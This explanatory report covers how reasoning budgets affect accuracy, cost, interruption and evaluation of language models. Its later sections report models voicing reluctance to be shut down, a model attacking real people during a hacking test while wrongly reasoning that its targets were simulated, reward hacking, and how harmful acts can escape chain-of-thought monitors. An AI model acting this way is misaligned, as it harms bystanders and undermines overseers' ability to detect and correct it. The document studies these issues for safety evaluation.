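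For most methods, the main failure was stopping before the model had a reliable answer. On two benchmarks of factual accuracy, some methods did worse than no reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B scored 46.5% with DEER and 52.4% when it answered immediately.

Stopping the chain also didn't always stop the reasoning. When the researchers cut Qwen3.5-4B off early, nearly half of its answers showed signs of further reasoning, such as "wait", "hmm" or a reopened thinking block. Answers from gpt-oss-20b almost never did. These are only rough signs, but an answer that continues the reasoning may use up some of the tokens the early exit was supposed to save.

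Zhou and colleagues, who defined the stop-now and finish probabilities, also got a negative result. They replayed 44 rules on chains from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. The rules that saved tokens lowered accuracy by between 0.9 and 45.5 points. Requiring both improvements is a demanding standard, because a customer might gladly give up 0.9 points for a large saving. The researchers also left out confidence and entropy rules because they hadn't stored the necessary probabilities. Two other rules never triggered at their published settings, because they need an answer after every reasoning step and the researchers had forced one only every 512 tokens.

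### Early exit or a plain token cap

An operator who wants shorter chains can also cut every chain at the same length and force an answer there. This needs no signal, and Dong and colleagues argue that any cleverer method should have to beat it. They call a question lost if full reasoning would have answered it correctly but the shortened chain doesn't. For each method, they used questions with known answers to choose the version that needed the least compute, among those they could be 95% confident would lose at most 5% of questions.

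The agreement rule saved fewer tokens than the fixed cap in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task tested. When the rule could instead be chosen from agreement, confidence, entropy and sudden jumps in confidence, the chosen rule still saved less than the cap in 13. A strict limit on losses explains much of this, because a signal that is sometimes strong when the answer is wrong can meet the limit only if it rarely stops the reasoning.

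Their own method trains a small classifier on the budget used so far, the model's confidence, the stability of its answers and the frequency of words such as "wait". On average it saved 22.7% of tokens, barely more than the cap's 20.5%, but the two methods could differ much more on a single dataset. With Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, the classifier saved 50.6%, compared with 33.6% for the cap. With the same model on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the classifier saved 19.2%, compared with 33.4% for the cap.

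These savings assume that the system can keep the chain in memory while it forces an answer. Otherwise it has to resend all the text to get the answer, and again to resume the reasoning. In the problem about Allen's age, a rule that forced six answers and stopped at 768 tokens would require resending 3,328 tokens of reasoning. If each resent token counts as a quarter of a newly written one, the total is equal to about 1,630 written tokens, compared with 1,065 for letting the model finish.

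A rule's safety also depends on the questions used to choose it. When Dong and colleagues moved rules from one task to another, the rules exceeded the 5% limit on lost questions in 18 of 44 pairs of tasks. Choosing the settings again on the new task brought the losses within the limit every time. A company with thousands of similar questions can choose new settings by checking the answers to a few hundred of them. A historian with one unusual letter has no similar questions to check, and would do better to let the model finish.

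## Can reasoning models keep to a budget, ration it and answer when interrupted?

Early-exit rules let the system decide when to stop a chain, but often the limit comes from outside. A historian whose archive closes at five needs an answer by then, and may not know the closing time when the model starts. Computer scientists use different kinds of algorithm depending on whether the deadline is known at the start, and they know exactly how much of the running time can be lost by converting one kind into the other.

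### Interruptible and contract algorithms

The delivery program that keeps the shortest route it has found is an interruptible algorithm, because it has a usable answer whenever someone stops it. A contract algorithm must know its budget in advance so that it can plan its work to fit. For example, a program with ten minutes to plan a city's bus routes might spend one minute on each of ten districts. If someone stops it after nine minutes, the last district will have no routes.

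Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002) write in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* that contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain. Russell and Zilberstein (1991) showed in *Composing Real-Time Systems* how to make any of them interruptible. The system runs the algorithm with a budget of 1 second, then restarts it with 2 seconds, 4, 8 and so on. When interrupted, it returns the result of the longest completed run.

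The worst moment to interrupt is just before a run ends, because the system has spent the time but has no result from it.

| Budget of the current run | Time when it ends | Longest finished run just before then | Share of elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 1 second | 33% |
| 4 seconds | 7 seconds | 2 seconds | 29% |
| 8 seconds | 15 seconds | 4 seconds | 27% |
| 16 seconds | 31 seconds | 8 seconds | 26% |

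The share never falls below a quarter. Once the run of length 2^*k* has finished, the next one ends at time

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*k* + 1) = 2^(*k* + 2) − 1,

which is less than four times 2^*k*. Until then, the user has a finished run of length 2^*k*, which is more than a quarter of the elapsed time.

If each run is *a* times as long as the one before, the guaranteed share is (*a* − 1)/*a*². This is highest when *a* = 2, at 25%, and falls to 22% when *a* is 1.5 or 3. Slower growth spends too much time on short runs, and faster growth makes the user wait too long for the next result. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (1999) that no sequence of runs on a single processor can guarantee more than 25%.

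A rough idea of the deadline helps. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020) adjusts the starting length so that one of the doubling runs ends exactly at the predicted deadline. If the prediction is right, that run takes up half the elapsed time instead of a quarter. If the interruption comes a moment early, the last finished run takes up only about a quarter. Aiming to finish 10% early lowers the share to 45% when the prediction is right, but protects against deadlines up to 10% early.

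### What doubling would cost with a language model

Suppose the historian's system runs a model five times, with budgets of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and then 16,000 tokens. The runs use 31,000 tokens in total, so at $25 per million the answer costs 78 cents, compared with 40 cents for the 16,000-token run alone. If the archive closes after the model has written 30,000 tokens, the last run is unfinished and the historian gets the answer from the 8,000-token run.

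Running chains in parallel shortens the wait for an answer but doesn't save tokens. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the best schedule on *m* processors guarantees that, whenever it is interrupted, it has finished a run lasting at least *m*/(*m* + 1)^((*m* + 1)/*m*) of the elapsed time, which is 47% for three processors. Three chains use three times as many tokens per second, so the guaranteed run is only about 16% of the tokens written, compared with 25% for a single processor.

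The construction assumes that a longer run is at least as good as a shorter one, which isn't always true of language models. It also throws away the shorter runs. With a language model, they would still be useful as extra votes, so doubling may waste less than the formula implies.

Letting one chain run and forcing an answer at the deadline uses less compute. Forcing the answer takes a few dozen tokens if the model answers briefly. Doubling is better only if a completed 8,000-token argument gives a better answer than a 30,000-token argument that was cut off, and it also requires a model that finishes within its budget.

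### Asking for a number of tokens

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, used GSM8K questions to test whether two Qwen3 models would keep to a budget stated in the prompt. The token counts are averages.

| Tokens requested | Qwen3-8B used | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B used | Qwen3-30B-A3B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 92.0% | 397 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | 90.0% | 479 | 94.0% |
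| 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% | 565 | 96.7% |

The requests had some effect. When Verma asked for four times as many tokens, Qwen3-8B wrote 70% more and the larger model 42% more. But Qwen3-8B went over the 256-token budget on 82.5% of problems and over the 1,024-token budget on 15.7%.

A contract algorithm may finish early, so using only 735 of 1,024 tokens isn't a failure. The overruns are the problem, because a user with a strict deadline would have no answer by then. Accuracy hardly changed with the budget, but these problems were easy for both models, so the result is weak evidence about harder ones. The test also covered only one family of models, which had no special training in following a stated length. *L1*'s model, which had such training, might keep to its budgets much better.

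Verma recommends a hard token cap for anyone who needs a firm limit. But with thinking turned on and a cap of 256 total tokens, Qwen3-8B used all of them for reasoning and scored 8.4%. The system therefore has to stop the reasoning early enough to prompt the model for an answer, and the model must be able to answer when interrupted.

### Interrupting a chain

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested open models on mathematics and programming. They generated a full chain for each problem, then interrupted it at points between 10% and 90% of its length. Because these points are fractions of each chain's own length, no chains drop out and the composition effect can't distort the results.

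When the researchers stopped the reasoning early and asked for an answer, accuracy generally rose with the length of the reasoning up to that point. In this respect the models behaved almost like interruptible algorithms. The exceptions involved Mistral's Magistral model, which sometimes did slightly better when interrupted late than when left to finish.

But the models did not always stop reasoning when interrupted. After an early interruption on a hard problem, the final answer could be up to ten times as long as usual, because the model continued reasoning in it. In programming tasks, it often reasoned in code comments. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. A curve of accuracy against thinking tokens can therefore understate the compute used for early answers. A historian who interrupts the model at closing time may also have to wait while it writes several more pages.

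When the model was made to start its mathematical answers in the required format, less reasoning leaked into them, but accuracy also fell. Some of the accuracy after early interruptions therefore came from reasoning that the interruptions were supposed to prevent.

The researchers also asked the models to hurry, without stopping them. On easy problems, this usually shortened the reasoning and did little harm. On AIME and programming problems, it lowered accuracy by up to 30%. Most of the new errors came from what the researchers call panic, in which the model uses less than 1% of its remaining token limit before ending its reasoning and giving a wrong answer. When the request came near the end of the reasoning, some models wrote more than they would have without it, because they discussed the request.

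Training or prompting a model to write less doesn't necessarily make it easier to hurry. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with Chain of Draft, a prompting method that asks for very terse reasoning. When they asked for a faster answer 30% of the way through AIME problems, the panic rate was 13.1%, compared with 3.8% for ordinary reasoning.

### New information partway through

The observations of Dean and Boddy's robot could go out of date while it deliberated. The same can happen to the historian's evidence. Suppose the model has concluded that the letter must be a fake because it has a ZIP code and is dated 1955. A colleague then checks the original and sees that the date is 1965. ZIP codes existed by then, so the model should drop its main argument and start looking for the building.

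To test this, Wu and colleagues changed a detail in each problem and supplied the correction during the reasoning. In one programming problem, the correction was that a jury's scores started at 1 rather than 0. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when corrections came late. The models often treated the correction as suspect and continued with the original problem, even though they had been instructed to expect updates.

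The researchers then added a few sentences after each correction, written as if by the model, saying that it had verified the update and would now revise its reasoning. This fully solved the problem on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced it on AIME and programming problems. It usually took fewer tokens in total than starting again.

These tests used only single corrections that were true and necessary. A model that accepts any message labelled as verified would presumably accept a false one, so the added sentences are safe only when the system controls who can send updates. Wu and colleagues also could not interrupt the hidden reasoning of commercial models, so their main results are for open models. If a short run needs an important correction, restarting it with the right information seems safer.

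### One budget for a whole exam

A budget often has to cover several questions, and using it well means choosing which ones to attempt. Suppose a model has 10,000 tokens for three questions. One is worth 2 marks and needs 8,000 tokens. The other two are worth 5 marks each and need 3,000 and 4,000. If the model starts with the 2-mark question, it runs out of tokens before finishing another and gets 2 marks, whereas leaving that question until last gets it 10.

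Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models exams of this kind, each with 5, 10 or 20 competition mathematics problems. The models could see all the questions and how many marks each was worth, and could answer in any order. A separate step after the reasoning collected the answers, so writing them down didn't count against the budget.

The researchers measured how the number of tokens a model used on a question correlated with the question's position in the exam, its difficulty and its marks. A correlation of zero means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

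| Questions in the exam | Later position | Greater difficulty | More marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | +0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.38 | +0.26 | +0.04 |
| 20 | −0.48 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

Models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and used less compute on the later ones. The number of marks a question carried made almost no difference to how much they used. In short exams they used somewhat more on harder questions, but Fan and colleagues think this was because models kept going once they were stuck, rather than because they had planned to.

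In 20-question exams, the five smaller open models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on 23%. The models also didn't choose the questions that offered the most marks per token. To measure this, the researchers had each model answer every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens, and gave a value of zero to questions it got wrong. In one set of ten-question exams, the questions that models worked on had a 59% overlap with the best-value ones, exactly what chance would produce, and a 76% overlap with the earliest ones.

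About a third of the tokens in those exams went to questions the same model had failed in its separate attempt. Some of this waste is unavoidable, because a model can't always know that a question is too hard until it has tried it, but it could see how many marks each question was worth.

Order mattered most when the hardest questions came first and carried the fewest marks. The two DeepSeek-V4 models, the strongest in the study, scored 16 to 19 points lower on these exams than on the same questions in the opposite order. Telling models to plan their budget helped them reach more questions. For the five smaller models, it raised the share of questions reached from 40% to 54% in the longest exams, but it didn't make them favour questions with more marks.

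An operator can avoid much of the problem by dividing the budget equally and asking each question separately. With 20 questions, this beat the shared budget for all seven models, by an average of 5 points. With five questions, the shared budget did better by 2.6 points. Separate prompts also prevent one question from interfering with another, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rationing. But a historian with twenty letters to check should probably send them one at a time and give more tokens to the letters that matter most.

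### Training for useful answers at every budget

Ordinary reinforcement learning does little to train a model to reach a good answer early, because it rewards the answer at the end of the chain. A model that finds the solution after 3,000 tokens may get the same reward as one that finds it after 7,900. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnytimeReasoner, a method that changes this reward.

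During training, the method cuts each chain at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. At each cut the model writes four short answers, which a program checks. If *aⱼ* is the share of correct answers at cut *j* and *Pⱼ* is the weight given to that budget, then

reward = *P*₁*a*₁ + *P*₂*a*₂ + *P*₃*a*₃ + *P*₄*a*₄.

With equal weights, a chain whose answers are right from 4,000 tokens onwards scores 0.75, and one whose answers are right only at 8,000 scores 0.25. The method also uses the scores at earlier cuts to decide how much credit each part of the chain gets. If the answer was already right at 4,000 tokens, the reasoning after that point gets little credit for a right answer at 8,000.

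The model also has to learn to give the best answer it can from unfinished reasoning. Qi and colleagues trained this skill separately, with equal training at every budget. They compared the results with GRPO, a standard training method that evaluates each attempt relative to other attempts at the same question. The table shows average scores on five sets of math problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

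| Training method | Average over 32 budgets | At 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| GRPO | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| AnytimeReasoner, rewarding only the full budget | 44.9% | 52.7% |
| AnytimeReasoner, rewarding all four budgets equally | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The full method beat GRPO by an average of 3 points across budgets. When it rewarded only answers at the full budget, it still beat GRPO by 1.9 points, so most of the gain came from the separate answer training and better credit assignment. Rewarding early answers added the other 1.1 points and barely reduced accuracy at 8,000 tokens.

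A 7-billion-parameter model also improved, by up to about 5 points across budgets, though its scores at the full budget were noisy. All the tests were in mathematics, where a program can easily check an answer drawn from a half-finished chain of reasoning. The method raises average accuracy but doesn't guarantee that a particular answer won't get worse. Qi and colleagues' argument that more thinking can't hurt assumes that the model always extracts the best answer from its reasoning.

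Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, also use partial chains, but put them in the prompt instead of training on them. They sample 64 chains per question, cut them at fixed lengths, force an answer from each and score it. For each length, they pick the pair of partial chains, one good and one bad, whose scores differ most. They put these pairs, without their answers, in the prompt before a new question.

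Average scores across budgets rose by between 1.9 and 17.1 points for all seven models tested, but results varied by task. On trip planning, Grok-3 satisfied 76.0% of the requirements on average, up from 66.8%, while GPT-4.1's average on AIME problems fell from 4.3% to 3.9%. The examples also lengthen the prompt. For trip planning, with cuts every 100 tokens up to 800, the eight pairs add about 7,200 tokens, though input tokens usually cost less than output tokens.

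Their main measure, the Anytime Index, can hide a drop in accuracy because it uses the best average score reached so far at each budget. Without the examples, GPT-oss-120B had an index of 63.8 on GPQA Diamond but scored 44.3% at the largest budget, so its accuracy had fallen substantially. A user who interrupted it at that point would have got these less accurate answers.

Zhang and colleagues leave training on such pairs to future work. Neither method teaches a model to hurry sensibly or accept a late correction, though Wu and colleagues suggest training on simulated interruptions, with penalties for leakage and panic. For shared budgets, Fan and colleagues point to *ROI-Reasoning* (2026), which trains models to solve or skip each question under a total token limit. The questions stay in a fixed order, so a model can save tokens by skipping a low-value question but can't answer the most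 valuable one first.

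## What a test at one budget says about behaviour at another

A larger budget can change a model's behaviour as well as its accuracy. A model that reasons for longer might express different attitudes, or complete a hacking task that it would otherwise have abandoned. Developers and governments test for such behaviour before a model's release, usually at one or a few budgets. Customers then run the model at other budgets.

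### Questions about being shut down

Alongside the tasks with distracting details, Gema and colleagues gave models fifteen sets of questions about attitudes that matter for safety, which Perez and colleagues published in 2023. In one question, the model reads that its developers have built a better assistant and will unplug it, and is asked whether it is okay with that. The researchers varied the reasoning budget and counted how often each model's answers showed no wish to preserve itself.

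As reasoning increased, this share fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3, and stayed at 71–72% for DeepSeek-R1.

Sonnet 4's explanations also changed with its reasoning budget. Without reasoning, it tended to write that it had no sense of self-preservation. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it acknowledged a preference for continuing to operate, but mostly discussed whether it was still useful. With 16,384, it described a "deep reluctance" to stop interacting with people, and often questioned whether the reluctance was real or simulated.

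Gema and colleagues say they focused on these questions because the trends were clear. Most of the other sets showed flat or noisy trends. If each of fifteen sets had a 5% chance of producing a clear trend by luck, there would be a 54% chance (1 − 0.95^15) that at least one would do so. The result is therefore better evidence that a budget can change a model's stated attitudes than that it usually does.

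Several models gave less desirable answers to questions about accepting changes to their goals once reasoning was turned on, but further reasoning made little difference. A test with reasoning off may therefore be a poor predictor of the same model's answers with reasoning on, even where the exact budget hardly matters.

### Whether the long or the short answer represents the model

Sonnet 4's quick denials look like a stock response from training, which is a reason to take the answers it gives after longer reasoning more seriously. When a person politely agrees to something at once but objects after thinking about it, the objection probably reveals more. Models that work on long tasks also reason a lot before they act, so their answers after longer reasoning may better predict what they do.

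But a long answer can also result from how the question is asked. Asking a model how it feels about being unplugged, and telling it to think harder, encourages it to write at length about its feelings, and each emotional sentence makes another one more likely. On the counting questions, longer reasoning led some models to wrong answers when they could have answered correctly right away. The short answer may be closer to the behaviour the developers deliberately trained.

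Both arguments depend on the model having one underlying attitude, which one of the answers reveals. A customer who will run the model with 16,000 tokens of reasoning doesn't need to settle that, because the relevant answers are the ones it gives with 16,000 tokens. Even at the same budget, though, choosing "not okay" on a questionnaire is weak evidence that a model would resist being shut down during real work.

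### A change of direction or more scatter

Sonnet 4's acceptance of shutdown may have fallen from 60% to 47% because it moved towards objecting, or because its answers became less consistent. A model choosing at random between two options would accept shutdown about 50% of the time, which is close to 47%. The percentages alone don't show which happened, but Sonnet 4's more emotional explanations suggest that it did move towards objecting.

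To tell these apart, a tester has to ask the same question many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this and divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

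The model's guesses at a letter's date are three years too late on average, with a standard deviation of six years. Its squared bias is 3² = 9 and its variance is 6² = 36, so its error-incoherence is 36/(9 + 36), or 80%. If the standard deviation were one year and the average stayed the same, error-incoherence would be 1/(9 + 1), or 10%.

The same calculation works for the shutdown questions if acceptance counts as 1, objection counts as 0, and the developers want a 1. These two models object equally often over 100 questions:

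| How the model answers | Objections | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Always accepts on 47 questions and always objects on 53 | 53% | 0% |
| Accepts 47% of the time on every question | 53% | 47% |

A developer could look for what the 53 questions have in common and train the first model on similar ones. The second model's problem isn't tied to particular questions. A tester who asked each question only once couldn't tell the two models apart.

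### Error-incoherence and reasoning length

Hägele and colleagues tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. They mostly used a logarithmic version of the formula, and report that squared error gives similar results. On science questions, programming tasks and the safety questionnaires, error-incoherence was higher for questions where the model's reasoning was longer on average. In one example, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and gave a different response on nearly every attempt.

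Difficulty could easily explain this, because models reason for longer on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at each GPQA question at the median length, and the attempts at each programming task at the median number of actions. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, although both groups were about equally accurate.

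Error-incoherence can differ at equal accuracy because the wrong answers can be more or less scattered. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a question with four options. If its wrong answers are always B, its error-incoherence is 60%, measured with squared error. If they are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it is 73%.

The comparison removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that length causes the scatter. Confusion on a particular attempt could produce both the length and the scatter. Critics have also pointed out that a short argument may be plausible for only one or two of the options, while a model can build a long one for any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then scatter more because of how the question is written, regardless of the model.

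The results from assigned budgets are more useful for choosing a setting, and they show the opposite trend. On GPQA, larger budgets improved performance and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The differences between naturally long and short attempts were much larger. Raising the effort level therefore probably won't make a model's errors more erratic. But if one attempt runs far longer than others on the same question at the same setting, that seems a good reason to ask again.

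Averaging answers also reduced error-incoherence. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. If the historian averages nine guesses at the letter's date, variance falls from 36 to 4 and error-incoherence falls from 80% to 31%.

Averaging across runs works for answers but often not for actions. If an agent (a model that carries out tasks using tools) deletes the only copy of a file in one run, averaging that run with eight in which it didn't won't restore the file.

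### Disputes about what the measure means

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI may fail in ways that look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal it wasn't trained for. Critics have objected to both their use of the word "incoherence" and their conclusion.

Error-incoherence differs from incoherence in the ordinary sense, which means being unable to carry out a plan. A program that gives the same wrong answer to everything would have an error-incoherence of zero, and a very capable model whose rare mistakes vary would score close to 100%. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors chooses at random, so a measure that treats variation between attempts as error would penalise good play.

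The objection is stronger for rare behaviour, because a high error-incoherence score doesn't rule out an occasional but quite purposeful failure. If a model gives the desired answer to a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These add up to 1 − *p*, so error-incoherence, which is variance's share of the total, equals *p*. A model that objects to shutdown on 1% of attempts therefore scores 99%, even if it gives the same reason and makes the same plan every time it objects.

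In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues stress that they measure the makeup of errors, not how often they occur, and that the method needs a well-defined target, which limits what it can show about hidden or open-ended goals. That limit seems decisive for the larger claim, because multiple-choice science questions can show whether a model's mistakes repeat but reveal little about how a model with an unwanted goal would pursue it. The research dates from the summer of 2025, so it doesn't cover the latest models.

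If a model behaves badly on 1% of attempts at a task, 30 attempts have a 26% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.99^30), and 300 attempts have a 95% chance. A single run at each effort level would almost certainly miss it at every level.

### Tests of ability with larger budgets

Evaluators also test models' capabilities, including ones they hope the models lack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published much of the recent evidence on how the results of these tests depend on the budget. Its token counts include everything an agent reads and writes during a task, so they are far larger than the reasoning budgets for a single answer.

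AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests by AISI and the company Irregular on private hacking exercises. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the budget doubles. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model above 20%, this one would, at that rate, pass the threshold at around 14 million tokens, and a test that stopped at 2 million would miss it. The price wouldn't keep people from using the larger budget, since AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average.

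The budget also affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses 80% reliability on hacking tasks. For the best models in its analysis, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The trend in time horizon over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

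Results can differ between budgets partly because bigger tasks need more tokens. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more tokens on the same task. AISI found that an agent used thousands of tokens on a task a person could finish in a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A low limit can therefore stop an agent that was making good progress. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

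Results outside hacking are more mixed. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the limits for six Anthropic and OpenAI models, the newest from March 2026. These are the average gains over the budgets that evaluators typically use:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
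| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small programming gains partly reflect high starting points. AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench is better evidence of a real plateau, because the token budget there grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems, and gains on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models.

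McFadyen and colleagues kept the reasoning limit at 16,000 tokens per model call. The extra budget went to more steps, more tool use and repeated attempts. The results therefore don't show what happens when a model reasons for longer before giving a single answer.

### Who can pick out the successful attempt

The scoring in these tests also favours large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers per run and counted a task as solved if any of them was right. This score can't fall as the budget grows, because later wrong answers don't cancel an earlier right one.

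Success rates fell on most benchmarks when only the first or last submission counted. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. Success rates did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because the models kept their correct solutions.

The benefit of a larger budget also depended on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model was told whether each submission was right, and 8.3 when it wasn't. Someone breaking into a computer gets this feedback automatically, because the attack either works or fails. A historian doesn't get it, so the same increase in budget is likely to help them less.

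The same budget might therefore help attackers more than defenders, and *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) offers some support for this. Success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with budget. On a benchmark of defensive security work, a larger budget did not meaningfully improve results, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score while using fewer tokens than some other models. However, one benchmark of each kind can't establish a general rule.

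### When extra budget makes little difference

Some models gain almost nothing from a larger budget. On the same Cybench challenges, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget brought negligible improvement for one unnamed model. That model often ran out of tokens, but it seems to have been using them unproductively, so running out did not mean that more tokens would help.

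METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a similar check on software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, working through the programming tool Claude Code, still seemed to be improving at the limit of 8 million tokens. When METR repeated the test with 32 million, the estimated time horizon barely changed. A curve that is still rising at the limit is therefore a reason to test further, but it does not reliably predict the result.

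A low token limit can also be enough to show that a model is very capable. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks in its hacking suite with only 2.5 million tokens. The tasks were too easy to measure the upper end of these models' ability, and a larger budget wouldn't have changed that.

### Predicting behaviour at a larger budget

Evaluators often estimate performance at many budgets from one set of long runs, by checking what each run had achieved after 1 million tokens, 2 million and so on. In a July note on measures of ability, METR (2026) warns that this gives the same results as separate runs at each budget only if expectations about the budget don't affect how the model works. An agent told it has 50 million tokens may spend the first 2 million exploring.

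With that caution, a test of ability gives a lower bound on what a model can do with a larger budget. If a model can break into a system with 2 million tokens, someone with 50 million can get the same result by letting it stop as soon as it succeeds. Failure at 2 million doesn't show that it would fail at 50 million. To rule out a dangerous ability, a tester needs a budget at least as large as a serious attacker could use, and has to give the model the feedback an attacker would have. To find out whether a model is good enough for a hospital, the tester should use the hospital's own budget and judge the answer the doctors would receive.

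A test of conduct at one budget doesn't give even a lower bound on how well a model will behave at another. With more reasoning, Sonnet 4's and o3's answers to the same questions changed in opposite directions, so a model's answers with little reasoning, good or bad, don't guarantee similar answers with more. Gema and colleagues recommend testing safety across the full range of reasoning lengths. Such testing doesn't remove other differences between a test and real use, including whether the model suspects it is being tested.

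Longer tasks add a risk even if the model's attitudes stay exactly the same. In a test of ability, one success can make up for many failures. With harmful actions, one failure can be enough, and later good behaviour may not undo it. If an agent has a probability *q* of doing something harmful at each step, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful action in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

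If an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of making at least one is 1% in a task of 10 steps and 39% in a task of 500. Real steps aren't independent. An agent might notice an early mistake and become more careful, or it might build the rest of its work on the mistake. A tester who has seen only 10-step tasks can't tell which will happen over 500 steps.

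## Can an overseer trust a long chain of thought?

A person or a second model can read what an agent writes over 500 steps and look for problems that shorter tests missed. The historian can do the same on a small scale by reading the long run's reasoning to see why the model named a building. How much this helps depends on what the reader hopes to learn.

The historian may want to know what led the model to its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Someone overseeing an agent may only want a warning before it does something harmful. That depends on monitorability, which is how well an overseer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. A reader may also take ten pages of careful-looking argument as a sign that the answer is right, but correctness is separate from both faithfulness and monitorability.

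A false explanation can still be a useful warning. During one of AISI's hacking evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, against real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It is therefore doubtful that the model attacked for the reason it wrote. But an overseer who saw it arguing on poor grounds that its targets weren't real would still have had good reason to stop it.

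*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides monitorability into legibility, which is whether a human can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. Neither guarantees that the final answer matches the reasoning. In the bidding experiment by Khaleti and colleagues, a reader of Phi-4-mini-reasoning's unclosed chains would often have predicted the wrong bid, however clear the text was.

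### Why hard tasks leave more to read

A model can do only so much computation per token, so when a task takes many steps, it has to write down intermediate results, which an overseer can also read. In a 2025 post, METR describes Google DeepMind research that found chains of thought are more faithful when the model needs them to complete the task.

Reading the chain has worked well in practice. The OpenAI paper *CoT Monitoring* used one model to check the reasoning of another, o3-mini, for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it. Checking the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. Even GPT-4o, a weaker model, could monitor o3-mini effectively.

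The argument applies only to behaviour that takes some working out. Suppose an agent keeps a company's accounts and tries to hide a theft across thirty invoices. It would have to keep track of the amounts it had changed, and would probably write them down in the chain. But the agent could delete the only backup with one command, and the chain might contain no sign of this among 20,000 tokens of ordinary bookkeeping. The overseer's chance of catching a harmful act depends on how much reasoning the act needs, which may be very little even in a long task.

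A longer chain of thought also gives a model more chances to reveal something it was supposed to leave out. If it has a 1% chance of mentioning a forbidden topic in each paragraph, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mention is 10% in 10 paragraphs and 95% in 300.

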